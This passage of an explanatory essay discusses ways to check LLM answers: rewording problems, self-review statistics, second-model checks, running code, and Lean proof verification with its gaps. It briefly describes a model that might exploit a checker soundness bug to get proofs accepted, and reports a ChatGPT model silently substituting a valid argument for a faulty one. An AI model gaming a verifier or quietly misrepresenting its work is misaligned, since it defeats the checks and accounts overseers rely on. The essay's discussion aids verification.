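The most informative changes to a problem are to details that shouldn't affect the answer. GPT-3's answer to the card problem changed when the cards came in a different order, and GPT-4 solved fewer story analogies when the correct story came second. For the cowboy riddle, one could ask about a hotel guest who arrives on Friday, stays three nights and leaves on Monday. If the model no longer mentions a horse, its earlier answer probably came from the famous version of the riddle.

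However, a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it no matter how the question is worded. Whoever rewords the question also has to keep its meaning the same, which for a difficult problem may require understanding it almost well enough to solve it.

### Asking a model to check the answer

A user can also ask the model to review its own work. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) reports results for GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a puzzle about planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems, and its revised plans were valid for 55. When it judged these revised plans, it rejected only one of the 55 valid ones but accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

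GPT-4 therefore accepted 92 of the 100 plans, and 54 of those 92 were valid. Because it accepted almost all the plans, its approval raised the chance that a plan was valid only slightly, from 55% for a plan picked at random to 59%. Its rejections were much more informative, since seven of the eight plans it rejected were invalid.

GPT-4 is an old model, and current models may be much better judges, but the calculation applies to any reviewer. It requires knowing how often the reviewer accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones, and both rates should be measured on problems like those it will judge. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* adds that such an estimate can't be more reliable than the reference answers and inputs it is based on.

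A second model from another company may catch mistakes that the first model misses when checking its own work. It helps most when the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the first model gets 10% of answers wrong and the second fails to flag 20% of wrong answers, whatever their cause. Then only 2% of all answers will be wrong and still pass the check. But if both models learned the same riddle from the same websites, the second may miss nearly all the errors that come from it.

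### Running code

A program can carry out a long calculation without the mistakes that models make. That is why GPT-4 did so much better when a program worked through the reordered alphabets and applied GPT-4's own rules for the invented language.

A program does what it was written to do, even if that is the wrong thing. If a model is asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7 but writes a program that adds them in base 10, the program will print 116 every time, so running it again can't reveal the mistake.

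Code is often more useful for testing an answer than for finding one. If the ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05, the total is $1.10 and the difference is $1.00, so the answer meets both conditions. The tempting answer of 10 cents fails because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. A short program can also test a Blocksworld plan by checking whether each move is allowed.

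Testing can't cover every case when there are infinitely many. For example, the formula *n*<sup>2</sup> + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number from 0 to 39, but for 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who tested the first 40 cases and concluded that the formula always gives primes would be relying on induction. Being certain about all cases requires a proof.

### What a proof checker guarantees

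Mathematicians can write proofs in a language that a computer can check. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. The check usually needs a computer because it involves so many steps. The checker applies fixed rules, so the length or confidence of an explanation doesn't affect the result.

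A proof written in Lean can have gaps. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) illustrates this with the theorem 2 = 2. If someone writes "sorry" in place of the proof, Lean treats the goal as reached, and this works for any statement, true or false. Mathematicians use "sorry" as a placeholder while they work on the rest, and Lean prints a warning about it. A reader can also ask Lean to list every unproved assumption behind a theorem.

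The checker may contain mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about Lean, mentions a recent soundness bug, a fault that could let a checker accept a proof of something false. An honest mistake in a proof is unlikely to trigger such a bug. The greater worry is that a model trained to get its proofs accepted might find the bug and exploit it. The post concludes that Lean code is an important signal, but that code written by AI needs some tests first. In many cases, including OpenAI's October manuscripts, nobody had yet done these tests systematically.

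AI has made this kind of checking far more practical. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's internal models formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. It was the last theorem left to formalise on a 20-year-old list of 100, and the post's author had been working on a different proof of it. The mathematician Taylor now uses AI to check his own papers in Lean, and has published instructions for others with a subscription to a leading model.

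Fermat's Last Theorem suits a proof checker especially well because its statement is short. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Very few people could check the whole proof by hand, but anyone who learns a little Lean can check that the code states the right theorem.

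### When the code proves something else

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but it can't check that this statement matches the one in the announcement. Suppose someone trying to prove a theorem about a certain kind of network makes a mistake in the definition, so that no network fits it. Every statement about all such networks is then true, just as every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Lean would correctly accept the proof even though the theorem would be worthless.

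theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, quotes Xena's finding that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw Lean files beside a paper could easily assume it did.

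Even when the code states the right theorem, its proof may differ from the written one. Suppose a paper argues that the sum of two odd numbers is always even because 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16. The conclusion is true, but two examples don't prove it. A model asked to translate this argument into Lean might write a valid proof using the fact that (2*a* + 1) + (2*b* + 1) = 2(*a* + *b* + 1). Lean would accept that proof even though the paper's argument is wrong.

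*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives real examples of such mismatches. In one, described in *A new study reveals that AI can produce computer-verified mathematical proofs* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the researchers gave a ChatGPT model a true statement with a faulty proof and asked for a translation into Lean. The model silently replaced the faulty reasoning with a valid argument.

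Their most prominent example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof concerns blow-up, in which a solution that starts out smooth breaks down after a finite time. Bastounis and colleagues show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The mismatch is no reason to doubt the theorem that Lean checked, and Hales includes Navier–Stokes blow-up with an external force in his list of formalised results. But readers can't use the Lean check as evidence that each step of the written proof is right, which matters if they want to learn from the argument or reuse part of it.

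Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do this for every case. Their result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people can still compare a particular paper with its code. To check only whether the theorem is true, they need to compare just the statement and its definitions.

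### Where caution matters most

A model's conclusion is much safer to use when it is easy to check. A wrong move in a Blocksworld plan shows up at once, but there is no comparable test for an interpretation of a contract or an explanation of why a company failed. People can still ask again, reword the question and consult another model, but several models can make the same mistake, so their agreement may be weak evidence. It is better to ask for the premises separately, check those that can be looked up, and treat the rest as unverified.

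Caution is also needed when a problem resembles a famous one, because the model may answer the famous version instead. The user can ask the model how its answer depends on the detail that differs, or move the problem to a setting where the famous answer makes no sense.

The more harm a mistake would do, the more reliable a model needs to be. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the answer is worth using only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. Even GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of that level of reliability on single attempts at the prompts in Google DeepMind's exam.

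Very high reliability is also hard to demonstrate. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 test runs on typical inputs without a failure. Kim and colleagues reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on the inputs where models were most likely to fail. Someone facing a single irreversible decision doesn't need to know the failure rate that precisely, and will usually do better to spend the effort checking the answer the decision depends on.
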